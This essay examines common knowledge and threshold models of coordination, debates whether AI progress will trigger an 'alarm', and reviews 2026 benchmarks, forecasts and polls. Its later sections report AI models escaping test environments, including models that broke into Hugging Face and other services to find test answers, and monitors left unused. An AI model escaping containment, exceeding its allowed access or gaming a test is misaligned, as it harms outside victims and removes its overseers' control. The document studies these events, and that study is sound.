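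In general, the riot reaches everyone only if, for every number *L* from 0 to 99, more than *L* people have thresholds of *L* or lower. The altered crowd fails at *L* = 1, since only one person has a threshold that low. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) describes a more extreme case, in which everyone has a threshold of 1. These people are far more willing to riot than Granovetter's crowd, whose average threshold is 49.5, yet nobody starts. Silence about AI within a company or a profession is therefore weak evidence that its members are unworried.

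Macy and Evtushenko also found that the outcome is less fragile than Granovetter's example suggests. In their simulations, people occasionally acted before reaching their thresholds or failed to act after reaching them. A little of this randomness made the results much more predictable, because someone usually acted early when participation would otherwise have stalled, and the effect grew with the size of the group. Randomness could even start a riot in a crowd with no instigator. Many thousands of people work on AI, so one missing person is unlikely to keep all of them quiet. It would be a more serious obstacle if a few critics spoke out but almost everyone else waited until half the field had done so.

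Thresholds are also hard to see from outside. Kuran (1989) argues in *Sparks and prairie fires* that people who come to dislike their government tend to hide their dislike while the opposition looks weak, a behaviour he calls preference falsification. A minor event can then make the opposition look slightly larger, and a government that seemed unshakeable can lose its support. Afterwards the revolution looks inevitable. If many AI researchers are hiding serious worries, a minor event could lead them to speak up. But unworried researchers would look the same from outside, and Kuran's theory gives observers no way to tell the two cases apart in advance.

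### Ceremonies, small circles and loudspeakers

Societies have long had ways of letting people see that others have seen something. Chwe (1998), in *Culture, Circles, and Commercials*, argues that mass ceremonies help create power by generating common knowledge, whatever their content. *From Weddings to Football, the Value of Communal Activities*, an article about Chwe's later book *Rational Ritual*, gives the example of a presidential inauguration. Everyone watching learns that everyone else is watching too, so each knows that the others know who the president is. Chwe explains some advertising the same way. When people want a product partly because others have it, its maker tends to advertise on popular, expensive television shows, whose viewers can assume that many others are watching.

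Common knowledge can also arise without any public event. In another of Chwe's models, four people would each join a protest if at least three people took part, counting themselves. Each learns whether another person is willing only by talking to them. Suppose they talk in a square, so that each speaks to two neighbors but not to the person opposite. Each then knows of three willing people, which is enough for a protest. But no one can tell whether a neighbor has heard from anyone else who is willing, so no one can count on their neighbors to turn up, and everyone stays at home. Suppose instead that three of them all talk to one another and the fourth talks to only one of the three. There are still four pairs who talk, but the group of three now has common knowledge that all its members are willing, and those three protest.

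Chwe's model also suggests that whom worried people should talk to depends on how many need to act together. Close friends tend to know each other's friends, so their ties quickly create common knowledge within small circles, which works well if a few people are enough to begin. If people will act only in large numbers, looser ties that reach further work better. Three worried engineers who talk among themselves might refuse an assignment together, but they could not arrange an industry-wide pause that way.

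All of this assumes that people distinguish common knowledge from weaker kinds of knowledge. Thomas, DeScioli, Haque and Pinker tested this in *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge* (2014). Participants could work alone for a certain profit or try to work with a partner for a larger one, which they received only if the partner made the same choice. More of them took the risk when a loudspeaker broadcast the payoffs than when a messenger informed both partners or each found out separately. People therefore seem to treat common knowledge as a special reason to coordinate. The experiment can't show how much common knowledge would matter between rival companies with lawyers, investors and years to negotiate.

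Steven Pinker, one of the experimenters, extended the idea to money, politics and everyday life in *When Everyone Knows That Everyone Knows…* (2025). The book also covers how people try to prevent common knowledge. The listener may understand a proposition made by innuendo, but both people can carry on as if nothing had been said. An AI company that describes a worrying result in vague language may benefit similarly, because readers who understand it can't be sure that other readers did.

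### When everyone follows the same signal

A public signal is information that each person receives knowing that the others receive it too. People can use it to judge both the state of the world and what others will do, so they have good reason to give it more weight than its accuracy alone would justify. Morris and Shin calculated how much more in *Social Value of Public Information* (2002).

In this model, each person wants to choose an action that fits the facts and matches what everyone else does. Each has one private signal and one public signal. If the two are equally accurate, someone who cared only about the facts would weight them equally. People who care as much about matching as about being right give the public signal two-thirds of the weight and their private signal one-third. Everyone is behaving sensibly, but any error in the public signal now affects the whole group, and much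 of what individuals noticed for themselves goes unused.

A more accurate public signal can sometimes leave the group worse off, because people rely on it even more. The economist Lars Svensson pointed out in 2006 that this happens only in unusual conditions, since the public signal has to be less than one-eighth as precise as each person's private information. He concluded that greater openness usually helps. For AI, the more practical concern is that people give public signals too much weight, whether those signals are reassuring or alarming. If a respected institute wrongly announced that a model was safe, engineers with private doubts might go along with it mainly because they expected their colleagues to.

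### Which responses need everyone at once

Grace thinks concern can build up gradually, so even common knowledge among five people is useful. Grace cites the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists discussed limits on recombinant DNA research. As Grace understands it, concern began with a few people worried about some experiments and then escalated, while other scientists remained opposed until the end. Chwe's circle of three and Granovetter's crowd support Grace's view, since both can act without a signal that reaches everybody.

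Gradual escalation can help even rivals if they can take small steps that the other side can see. Suppose the gains and losses in the game between Alder and Birch build up evenly over a year. If Alder pauses for one week and resumes unless Birch has joined, it risks about 0.06 instead of 3, and the confidence it needs falls from 75% to about 6%. But this works only if Birch can check that Alder has really stopped, if Alder can resume without lasting harm, and if Birch would rather join the pause than exploit it. An AI company can train a model out of its competitors' sight, so the first condition is hard to meet. Grace's optimism is therefore easier to accept for the spread of concern than for a joint pause, which would probably depend more on advance promises and some way to check them than on gradual persuasion.

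Many other responses to AI risk don't depend on coordination in this way. A researcher who moves into safety work, a foundation that pays for it or a company that tests its models more thoroughly can do some good even if nobody else does the same. Better evidence of the danger may be enough to get them to act. Common knowledge might even hold them back when one volunteer seems to be enough, through the same diffusion of responsibility as in the seizure experiment.

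Yudkowsky addressed his essay largely to people deciding whether to start work on the problem. Starting work is one of the responses that least need everyone to act at once. A researcher who expects colleagues to laugh still has a threshold above zero, but while Alder needs to hear from Birch, the researcher may need only a few sympathetic colleagues.

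## Will advances in AI ever set off an alarm by themselves?

In a 2017 essay, Yudkowsky predicted that no advance in AI, short of AGI itself, would be an undeniable sign that AGI is close. He also predicted that people would therefore go on feeling foolish about voicing alarm until it was too late. The first prediction could come true without the second, and by December 2026 there was enough evidence to check them separately.

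### Why every sign stays arguable

Yudkowsky begins by noting that an invention can look distant to the people about to make it. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, but they flew in 1903. Enrico Fermi doubted in 1939 that uranium could sustain a chain reaction, but he ran the first sustained one in 1942.

Both stories are broadly true. Wilbur told the first one himself in a 1908 speech, recalling a remark he had made after a discouraging season of glider trials. The second comes from the physicist Leo Szilard, who recalled Fermi calling a chain reaction a remote possibility and, when pressed, putting it at 10%. Yudkowsky reports this as 90% confidence that it was impossible, which is the same number but sounds much more settled. At least one insider did see it coming. Szilard had thought of the chain reaction in 1933, and by the summer of 1939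 he was worried enough to help Einstein write a warning to President Roosevelt. Experts have also expected advances too soon. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

The history therefore supports the modest claim that how distant something feels to an expert is a poor guide to how far off it is. Yudkowsky's argument requires no more than that. He grants that people also said "fifty years" when it really was fifty years, but argues that it feels the same to them when the event is much closer.

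People outside the leading project are even less able to see a breakthrough coming. Its timing depends on what the few best-informed people know, and the average researcher doesn't have that knowledge. Most of the world learned that atomic bombs existed from the headlines about Hiroshima.

Researchers also tend to judge how far off advanced AI is by how hard their work is today, although their tools keep improving. Yudkowsky asked on Twitter how old a result in neural networks had to be before one computer science graduate could reproduce it in a week, and the most common answer was five years. But people at the frontier are paid to work on whatever is still difficult, so their work never starts to feel easy, and they can't rely on that feeling to warn them that advanced AI is close.

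Yudkowsky suspected that most confident talk about AGI being far away wasn't based on any model of progress. At a conference he asked a panel of well-known researchers for the least impressive thing they were very sure AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One said that programs would not reach 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which a reader needs common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. The best programs then scored between 50 and 60%. The forecast seems to have held for the two years, but only narrowly, since language models passed 80% in 2019. Yudkowsky also points to a survey in which a change of wording moved the forecast date for full automation by 77 years.

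The last step in the argument is that when a machine does something impressive, this may show that the task was easier than it looked, as well as what the machine can do. Some people had thought that a program would need something like general intelligence to win the world chess championship, but Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 with methods that were useful for little except chess. AlphaGo's methods were fairly general, in Yudkowsky's view, and its success made him think that AI was further along. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs of the day, had guessed that beating a top professional would take about ten years, and AlphaGo did it in two. Even so, anyone who preferred to could still say that Go had turned out to be easy.

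A calculation shows why such arguments don't end. Suppose two researchers each think there is a 20% chance that AI is close to general reasoning, and that if it is, it will certainly pass a particular test. They disagree about whether a narrow trick could pass it anyway. The first thinks there is a 50% chance of that, so when an AI passes, her estimate rises from 20% to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or 33%. The second thinks the chance is 5%, so his estimate rises to 83%. Neither has made a mistake, and they can't tell from the result who was right about the trick. More tests would help if each needed its own trick, since three passes would bring the first researcher up to 67%. If one trick works for all three, passing them all is no more evidence than passing one.

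Yudkowsky concluded that there would be many warning signs but no alarm. He guessed that shortly before the end, skeptics would say that no AI was writing computer science papers or holding a truly sensible conversation.

### Ozone, DNA and concern by degrees

Grace agrees with about half of this. She has no strong view on whether an alarm for AGI will come, but she doubts that anyone needs one. If most people once thought the world was flat, they changed their minds without any single event making that belief embarrassing. She expects concern about AI to build gradually in the same way.

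Yudkowsky therefore treats the lack of an alarm as a reason to stop waiting and act. Grace thinks that someone whose best guess was to do nothing should not act merely because no alarm is coming, but should keep reading the evidence and correct for the likelihood that being around other people has made them too calm.

Grace's examples include recombinant DNA and the ozone layer, which she says she looked up quickly on Wikipedia. The full history of ozone is less tidy than her version. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that the chemicals in spray cans and refrigerators would destroy ozone, before anyone had observed a loss. The National Academy of Sciences backed them in 1976, and the United States banned most aerosol uses two years later. Governments signed a first treaty in March 1985, two months before British scientists published their discovery of the hole over Antarctica.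 Up to this point, the history fits the gradual escalation that Grace describes. But the first treaty required no cuts. The Montreal Protocol, which did, came after the discovery of the hole. The hole probably made some difference, although the chief American negotiator, Richard Benedick, later wrote that the delegates had set it aside because its cause was still uncertain.

Recombinant DNA is the clearer case. In 1971 Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumors in rodents into bacteria of a kind that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after another biologist objected. In 1974 Berg and several colleagues publicly asked for a pause on certain experiments, and the following year the Asilomar conference replaced the pause with safety rules. Nobody had fallen ill, and there was no event everyone could point to. The example supports Grace's case less than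 it might, because AI developers in 2026 are in nearly the opposite position from those biologists. The biologists' field was small, most of it depended on public funders who could enforce the rules, and commercial rivalry had barely begun.

Grace also considers Hiroshima, perhaps the closest thing in history to a sign that nobody could deny. Japan had still not surrendered three days later, when the United States bombed Nagasaki. Everyone knows to leave the building when a fire alarm sounds, but people can all see the same danger and still not know, or not agree on, what to do about it.

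### The milestones of 2026

When FrontierMath Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best AI score was about 5%. Its 50 research-level problems can take experts weeks to solve, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. GPT-5 Pro later scored 13% and GPT-5.4 Pro 38%. In May 2026, traders on Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, a play-money prediction market, gave only a 4% chance that any AI would reach 90% by the end of the year. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% that September. In China, henry (2026) wrote in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* that the last high wall of AI mathematics had come down.

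The results were still open to dispute. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* discloses that OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has the solutions to 28 of the 48 problems used for scoring. GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the problems OpenAI had not seen (55%) than on those it had (25%), which makes this less of a concern, though the gap could be chance. Epoch AI also revised FrontierMath in June 2026 to deal with errors in 42% of its problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. A model can't get credit for a right answer if the answer key is wrong, so the corrections probably explain some of the jump from 38%.

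Adamczewski and Bloom then introduced a new test in *FrontierMath Erdős*, made up of 68 conjectures associated with the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, all still open in August 2026. An AI scores by proving or disproving a conjecture in a form that a computer can check, on a budget of $300 per problem. Astra got 3%, or about two problems. A reader who had seen only one of Astra's scores could therefore conclude that it had nearly mastered mathematics or that it had hardly begun. Yudkowsky would recognize this pattern. But testers were by then using problems that no human has solved, and it is difficult to see how much harder they can make the tests.

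ARC-AGI-3 is an even better candidate for an alarm, because its makers designed the series to measure how far AI still is from AGI. It puts a model into unfamiliar games without telling it the rules or the goal. ARC Prize, the organization behind the test, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. Its overall score depended on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which let it carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% with one that preserved its hidden reasoning from one step to the next.

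Informed people interpreted this result very differently. François Chollet, who created the test, said that progress was twice as fast as he had predicted and brought forward his forecast for AGI, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026). Constantin (2026) concluded, in the words of its title, that *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, called the result impressive but no proof of AGI, and expected the model to have plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world. He was also delighted, because he had argued for years that AI would need the kind of symbolic world model that Astra seemed to be building.

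Even the broad indexes, which combine many tests, differed on how much had changed. Astra came first on Epoch AI's index, but Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that its lead came from mathematics and that it still trailed a rival model at programming. Another tester, Artificial Analysis, gave it the same score as its predecessor.

The mathematical proofs of that autumn should have been harder to dispute. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, showing that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. More results followed in November: AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the 1970s, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with AI. A computer can check the Navier–Stokes and VP ≠ VNP proofs line by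 line, so no one can attribute them to a faulty answer key or a generous harness. Writing in November in "VP ≠ VNP", the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called the VP ≠ VNP result his field's most important of the year so far.

But people can agree that a result is correct and still disagree about what it means. A proof is the clearest example of a task on which a machine can check its own success. If a researcher doubts that skill at such tasks carries over to messier work, a correct proof gives her no reason to change her mind. In terms of the earlier calculation, she thinks the AI is using one trick to pass all the tests.

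### Two essays on November 10

An estimate by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, moved some forecasters more that autumn than any test score or proof. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would be unsurprising. It guessed that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

On November 10 the AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, responded by bringing its forecasts sharply forward. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. By this they mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They say that pausing or substantially slowing the leading companies is incredibly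 urgent.

In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was running at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that their forecasts had hardly changed. Less than three months later, they interpreted METR's estimate as putting AI's contribution to progress five months ahead of the scenario. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given a speed-up that large by November less than a 4% chance. These professional AI forecasters were surprised by something that Anthropic's staff could presumably see at work, which fits Yudkowsky's point about the best-informed few.

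On the same day, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organization in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* and set out its view of the same period. They too call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think it will affect society only as fast as people and organizations can change. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. In their first tests of AI agents on open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers. They mainly want stronger institutions and a society better able to withstand harm, whereas the AI Futures Project wants a pause.

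Two of the three had made a similar argument in April 2025 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which compared AI to electricity and the internet. A year and a half of record-breaking AI results had made them more emphatic about AI's importance but had not changed their minds about what would hold it back.

METR's estimate is harder for them to dismiss than a benchmark because it concerns the pace of work at an actual company, but it is a rough judgment and covers only one company. Lifland and colleagues say that they published in a hurry and may have made modeling errors, though they doubt that any would overturn their conclusions. Kapoor and colleagues' rejected papers are also evidence, but they come from early tests of models that will soon be out of date. If companies still want their human researchers at the end of 2027, the AI Futures Project will have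 been wrong.

Yudkowsky's first prediction has held up well so far. He made an exception for AGI itself, but even that exception may not hold. When Astra came out, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed people to "the AGI era", while Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, settled on "proto-AGI". If people can't agree on whether AGI has arrived, its arrival won't be a clear signal either. The skeptics' complaint about computer science papers is also almost the one he imagined, except that AIs now write the papers and skeptics say the papers aren't good enough.

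The prediction was a fairly safe one, though. Hardly anything in history has been a sign that everyone recognized and agreed on, which is Grace's point. Yudkowsky also expected people to stay in roughly the same state of uncertainty until very near the end, and that is harder to square with forecasters who moved their dates by a year or more in one autumn. (He could reply that it is very near the end.)

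Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, was exasperated by the episode. The companies had been describing their own acceleration for months, and he asked whether people had really needed to hear it from three people at METR before they believed it. It seems many did. Companies have reasons to exaggerate, while METR is an outside body that put its name to a number, much as Stephen Hawking put his to a warning in Grace's example. Among the few people who follow AI forecasts, METR's report came closer to being a fire alarm than Tier 4 or the Riemann hypothesis did.

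### Is it still embarrassing to be alarmed?

Yudkowsky's second prediction has been much less accurate. *Big AI to humanity* (Butterick, 2026) describes how, in September 2026, workers at one AI company were posting gloomy messages about possible human extinction, and opinion pieces in major American newspapers were demanding action. In November, Paul Christiano, one of the best-known AI safety researchers, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AIs might take over within six to twelve months, and called for a pause.

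All this happened without an undeniable sign. People seem to have gradually come to feel that it was acceptable to worry, because of well-known people, colleagues who spoke first and events such as the hack in July, as Grace expected. Yudkowsky foresaw some of this. He noted that Elon Musk and the computer scientist Stuart Russell had already made the subject more respectable, but doubted that more of the same would be enough. He also thought that any general panic would start for terrible reasons, such as a Hollywood film, but the reasons in 2026 did concern AI.

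The embarrassment persists in some circles. Matthew Butterick, a lawyer who is suing several AI companies, thinks that a catastrophe from badly aligned AI is becoming more likely. Yet he is careful to distance himself from talk of rogue AIs designing viruses, which he files under the "Skynet fallacy" and regards mainly as an outlet for fear. *The left is missing out on AI* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) criticises much of the political left for deciding that AI is something to hate, mock and ignore. Among people who think this way, it is embarrassing to believe that the technology works well enough to be dangerous. Grace saw a similar division into camps over climate change.

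An alarm can also give people permission for a mild response but not a drastic one. Grace notes that if an alarm makes it reasonable to go and take a look, a person who privately thinks it is time to jump out of the window is hardly better off than before. By late 2026 an AI researcher could probably say at dinner that the technology was frightening, but it was harder to tell an employer to stop training its next model. Even Mowshowitz, who thinks that humanity needs more time, was worried that some people were overreacting.

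Yudkowsky's warning about waiting may hold up better than his prediction about embarrassment. He wrote that if alarm became common knowledge, those who had waited for it would be "sadly late to help". If Kapoor and colleagues are right about how slowly organizations change, there may still be plenty of time, but on Lifland and colleagues' forecast, anyone who waited for worry to become respectable had only about a year left to act.

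## What happened when OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026?

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face announced that an AI system working on its own had broken into part of its network over a weekend and reached some internal datasets and credentials. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company had removed the intruder and told law enforcement, but didn't know which AI model was responsible. It seems to have assumed that a person was behind the attack, using either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or a freely available one. (A reader commented that this was the plot of the second *Terminator* film. Another replied that it was the third.)

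Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. They had been taking a test of hacking ability with some safeguards switched off. During the test, they left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers. Nobody had told them to attack another company, which makes this a case of loss of control. OpenAI (2026) called it an "unprecedented cyber incident" and promised a fuller account.

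The details came out slowly. Forlini (2026) quoted Helen Toner, who runs a technology policy center at Georgetown University, asking for more details "so we can learn from it rather than blowing past it" in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*. In late July, Hugging Face published a 23-page account of the attack, which a reporter for Fortune (2026) likened to a science fiction novel. OpenAI added that its models had also got into accounts on four other online services. It published its full technical report on August 26, the same day as a separate investigation by METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research.

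According to OpenAI's report, one of its teams noticed in late May, about seven weeks before the security alert that exposed the hack, that models were getting onto the internet when they weren't supposed to. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand what was happening, and the tests resumed. OpenAI also had monitors that would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face, but it was not running them on these tests.

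### Was it a warning shot?

The hack closely fits the definition of a warning shot. Nate Soares told the Associated Press that people should take it as a warning shot "to not make them smarter". He thought this would probably require global collaboration. Marius Hobbhahn, whose company Apollo Research tests models for deception, called it a wake-up call about loss of control and about security at AI companies. OpenAI called it a warning shot "for us and for the world".

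Others thought the alarm was overdone. In *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, the Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun pointed out that people have launched cyberattacks for as long as the internet has existed, and that the models' skills are also useful for defense. He noted that OpenAI needed to raise money and was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that investors take stories about dangerous models as a sign that the models are powerful. Other critics argued that the outcome was hardly surprising after OpenAI had turned off some of the safeguards. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer at the AI Now Institute, told Booth that the test environment had never been properly sealed.

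The suspicion about OpenAI's motives is reasonable, but Hugging Face detected the break-in itself and announced it before OpenAI did, so the story doesn't depend on OpenAI's word. The point about safeguards is stronger, because when OpenAI later reran the test with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT, its models' tendency to attack computer systems fell more than a hundredfold. The hack is therefore a poor guide to how the products people use will behave. But developers sometimes have to remove safeguards to find out what a model can do, so this danger will recur whenever they test a more capable one. A badly sealed environment also helps to explain how the models got out, but not why they went on to attack another company.

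An OpenAI employee told Booth anonymously that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". Models had escaped from test environments before, and the company had tried to patch each gap. The day before it admitted to the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI had disclosed that it had shut down another internal system after a model escaped. Anthropic had disclosed a similar case in April, which it discovered when the model emailed one of its researchers, who was having lunch in a park.

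So the people with the most evidence had partly got used to such escapes. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described the same thing at NASA, where engineers saw damage to the space shuttle's seals on flights before the Challenger disaster of 1986 and gradually came to treat it as acceptable. She called this the normalization of deviance. Unlike the earlier escapes, the one in July had an outside victim that had already gone public and called in law enforcement, which probably helps to explain why it drew so much more attention.

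### What the polls can and can't show

If the hack had alarmed the public, opinion polls from before and after July should differ, but few pollsters asked the same question both times. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in March, reported that a growing number of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. In September, a second Quinnipiac poll with the same title found that 53% expected more harm than good, little changed from March. Pessimism had been growing before the hack and seems to have leveled off between the two polls. The question is an imperfect test, though, because someone could become frightened of rogue AI without expecting it to harm their daily life.

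Polls on the pace of AI show no jump either. In May, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that the figure was 64% in an October poll by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research. The pollsters use different methods, so the drop may not reflect a change in opinion.

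One reason for the small effect could be that so many people were already worried. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported a survey of 3,008 registered voters that ended on June 3. It found that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters expected extinction but didn't name AI, and only about 2% expected it and did. A warning shot therefore had much more room to change how high people ranked the danger than whether they believed in it.

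Fear of extinction did grow over the longer term among liberals, but not among conservatives. In September, YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that 61% of liberals were concerned about this, up from 42% in 2023. The share of conservatives was almost unchanged at 44%. The hack can't explain all of the rise, because YouGov (2025) had already found concern increasing between March and June 2025. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a similar divide later in September, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans calling the risks of AI very serious.

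By then, other events could also have been raising public worry about AI. In mid-September, leaders of the companies building the most advanced models called for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, and Anthropic insiders were giving warnings of their own. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) linked its poll results to warnings from industry figures, and YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* referred to a series of warnings that week. If a poll finds more worry in late September, it is impossible to tell how much of the increase the July hack caused.

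Even after the hack, more Americans feared human misuse of AI than rogue AI. Quinnipiac found in September that 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. When asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

### Who changed course, and why

The hack's clearest effect was on OpenAI. The company paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn by trial and reward, on the latest models it meant to release. It moved staff to security and safety work, and its largest planned training run was still on hold when it published its findings in late August. But the hack was only one of the two reasons it gave for tightening its safeguards. The other was "the capabilities of our upcoming Astra model", which OpenAI had judged might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks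 without human help. OpenAI would probably have had to do some of this work even without the hack. The pause was also short enough that outside testers were publishing Astra's scores in September.

On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, the AI safety law that it had lobbied against the year before. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for incidents such as breaking into computer systems, and to have better security throughout development. These are nearly the same measures that OpenAI had failed to take in July, which is good evidence that the hack shaped the request.

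The request may also have had a commercial motive. Darren Kimura, a chief executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, noted that smaller competitors might struggle with costs that a company of OpenAI's size could absorb. We can't tell the motive from the request alone, because a company that sincerely wanted everyone to be careful, and had just paid heavily for its own precautions, would also want the law to make its rivals pay for theirs.

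In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California's agencies to develop new AI safety plans. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), published on September 18, described him as facing alarm over "rogue AI incidents" and reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier. The hack was the best known of those incidents and surely contributed. But news of the order came eight weeks after OpenAI's disclosure and in the same week as the warnings from the industry, which suggests that the hack alone was not enough to prompt it.

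The hack's influence on President Trump is the hardest to see. On September 14, nearly eight weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, September 2026, "Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'"), which he presumably would not have done if the hack had persuaded him. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", so long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, November 2026, "Trump says AI risks can be managed").

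Several later events are better candidates. Company leaders had called for a slowdown, and midterm elections were approaching, with data centers an issue in major races. In October, 67% of Americans disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, and he set up a federal task force on it.

The president may also have changed his mind less than the two quotations suggest, since a person can accept mild precautions and still think that talk of extinction is nonsense. In June, before the hack, he had already signed an executive order creating a kind of guardrail, a process for the government to vet the most advanced models for national security risks before their release. On November 19 he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, "Trump warns against robust regulations", November 2026).

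### What makes a disaster change policy

Political scientists have studied this sort of event for decades. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) calls it a potential focusing event, meaning one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or suggests that greater harm could follow, and becomes known to officials and the public at practically the same time. The last condition makes the event a public signal, because everyone knows that officials can't quietly deal with the problem before anyone asks about it.

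Birkland included the word "potential" because many such events change nothing. A lot depends on whether an organized group has a proposal ready. After large earthquakes in the United States, scientists and engineers pressed for research and safer buildings. Hurricanes had few comparable advocates, so Congress talked mainly about relief for the victims. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of March 1989 is the classic example of an event that did change policy. Congress had been arguing for over a decade about who should pay for oil spills, and seventeen months after the tanker ran aground it passed a law that settled the question and required safer ships. The spill broke a deadlock over existing proposals. Newsom's order fits this pattern, since it drew on a bill that California's legislators had written in 2024.

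Nuclear power is a closer match for AI because two organized camps were already fighting over it. Opponents took the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979 as proof that the technology was dangerous, while defenders pointed out that the reactor's containment had held and nobody had died. Soares and Thickstun disagreed about the Hugging Face hack in much the same way.

Even so, Three Mile Island changed how the industry ran its plants. President Carter appointed a commission within weeks, and the regulator stopped issuing operating licenses for about a year. By December the power companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. They had a strong reason to cooperate, because another accident at any one company could have turned the public against all of them. AI companies are partly in the same position, but unlike the nuclear utilities, they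 have to worry that rivals will take their customers while they fix safety problems.

The explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986 was far worse, and countries drew very different conclusions from it. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987 and their government closed its plants, but France went on building. American companies argued that their reactors were nothing like the Soviet design. Even at Chernobyl, the surviving reactors went back into service, and the last ran until 2000. The most widely shared response was a modest treaty, adopted within five months, that obliged governments to tell each other promptly about nuclear accidents that could cross borders.

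Anthony Downs argued in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972) that public concern about a problem tends to surge after a dramatic event, then decline as people realize what solving it would require. There is good evidence that private behavior follows a similar pattern. Gallagher found in *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (2014) that Americans bought more flood insurance in the year after a large flood, even though one flood has little bearing on when the next will come. The number of policies then fell steadily to its earlier level.

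By this standard, the Hugging Face hack held attention fairly well. CBS News was still covering it seven weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* (2026). Journalists kept returning to the hack because of new warnings about AI, so attention might have faded much sooner in a year with fewer warnings.

It is too early to say that the hack failed as a warning because it hasn't produced a federal law. By the beginning of December 2026, less than five months had passed, and Congress took seventeen months to pass a law after the Exxon Valdez oil spill. But AI models, unlike oil tankers, can become much more capable while Congress deliberates. The institute that power companies set up after Three Mile Island may be a better precedent. It was running within a year of the accident and still inspects plants more than four decades later, though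 most people have stopped thinking about the accident.

### How good an alarm was it?

The hack was strong evidence, but mostly for people who had doubted that a model would do such a thing outside a laboratory. Epoch AI had already expected models to be capable of it, and some OpenAI staff had seen smaller versions. The public had less to learn from it than one might think, because many voters already expected the worst. OpenAI's leaders probably learned the most, since they found out how little they knew about what was happening on their own systems.

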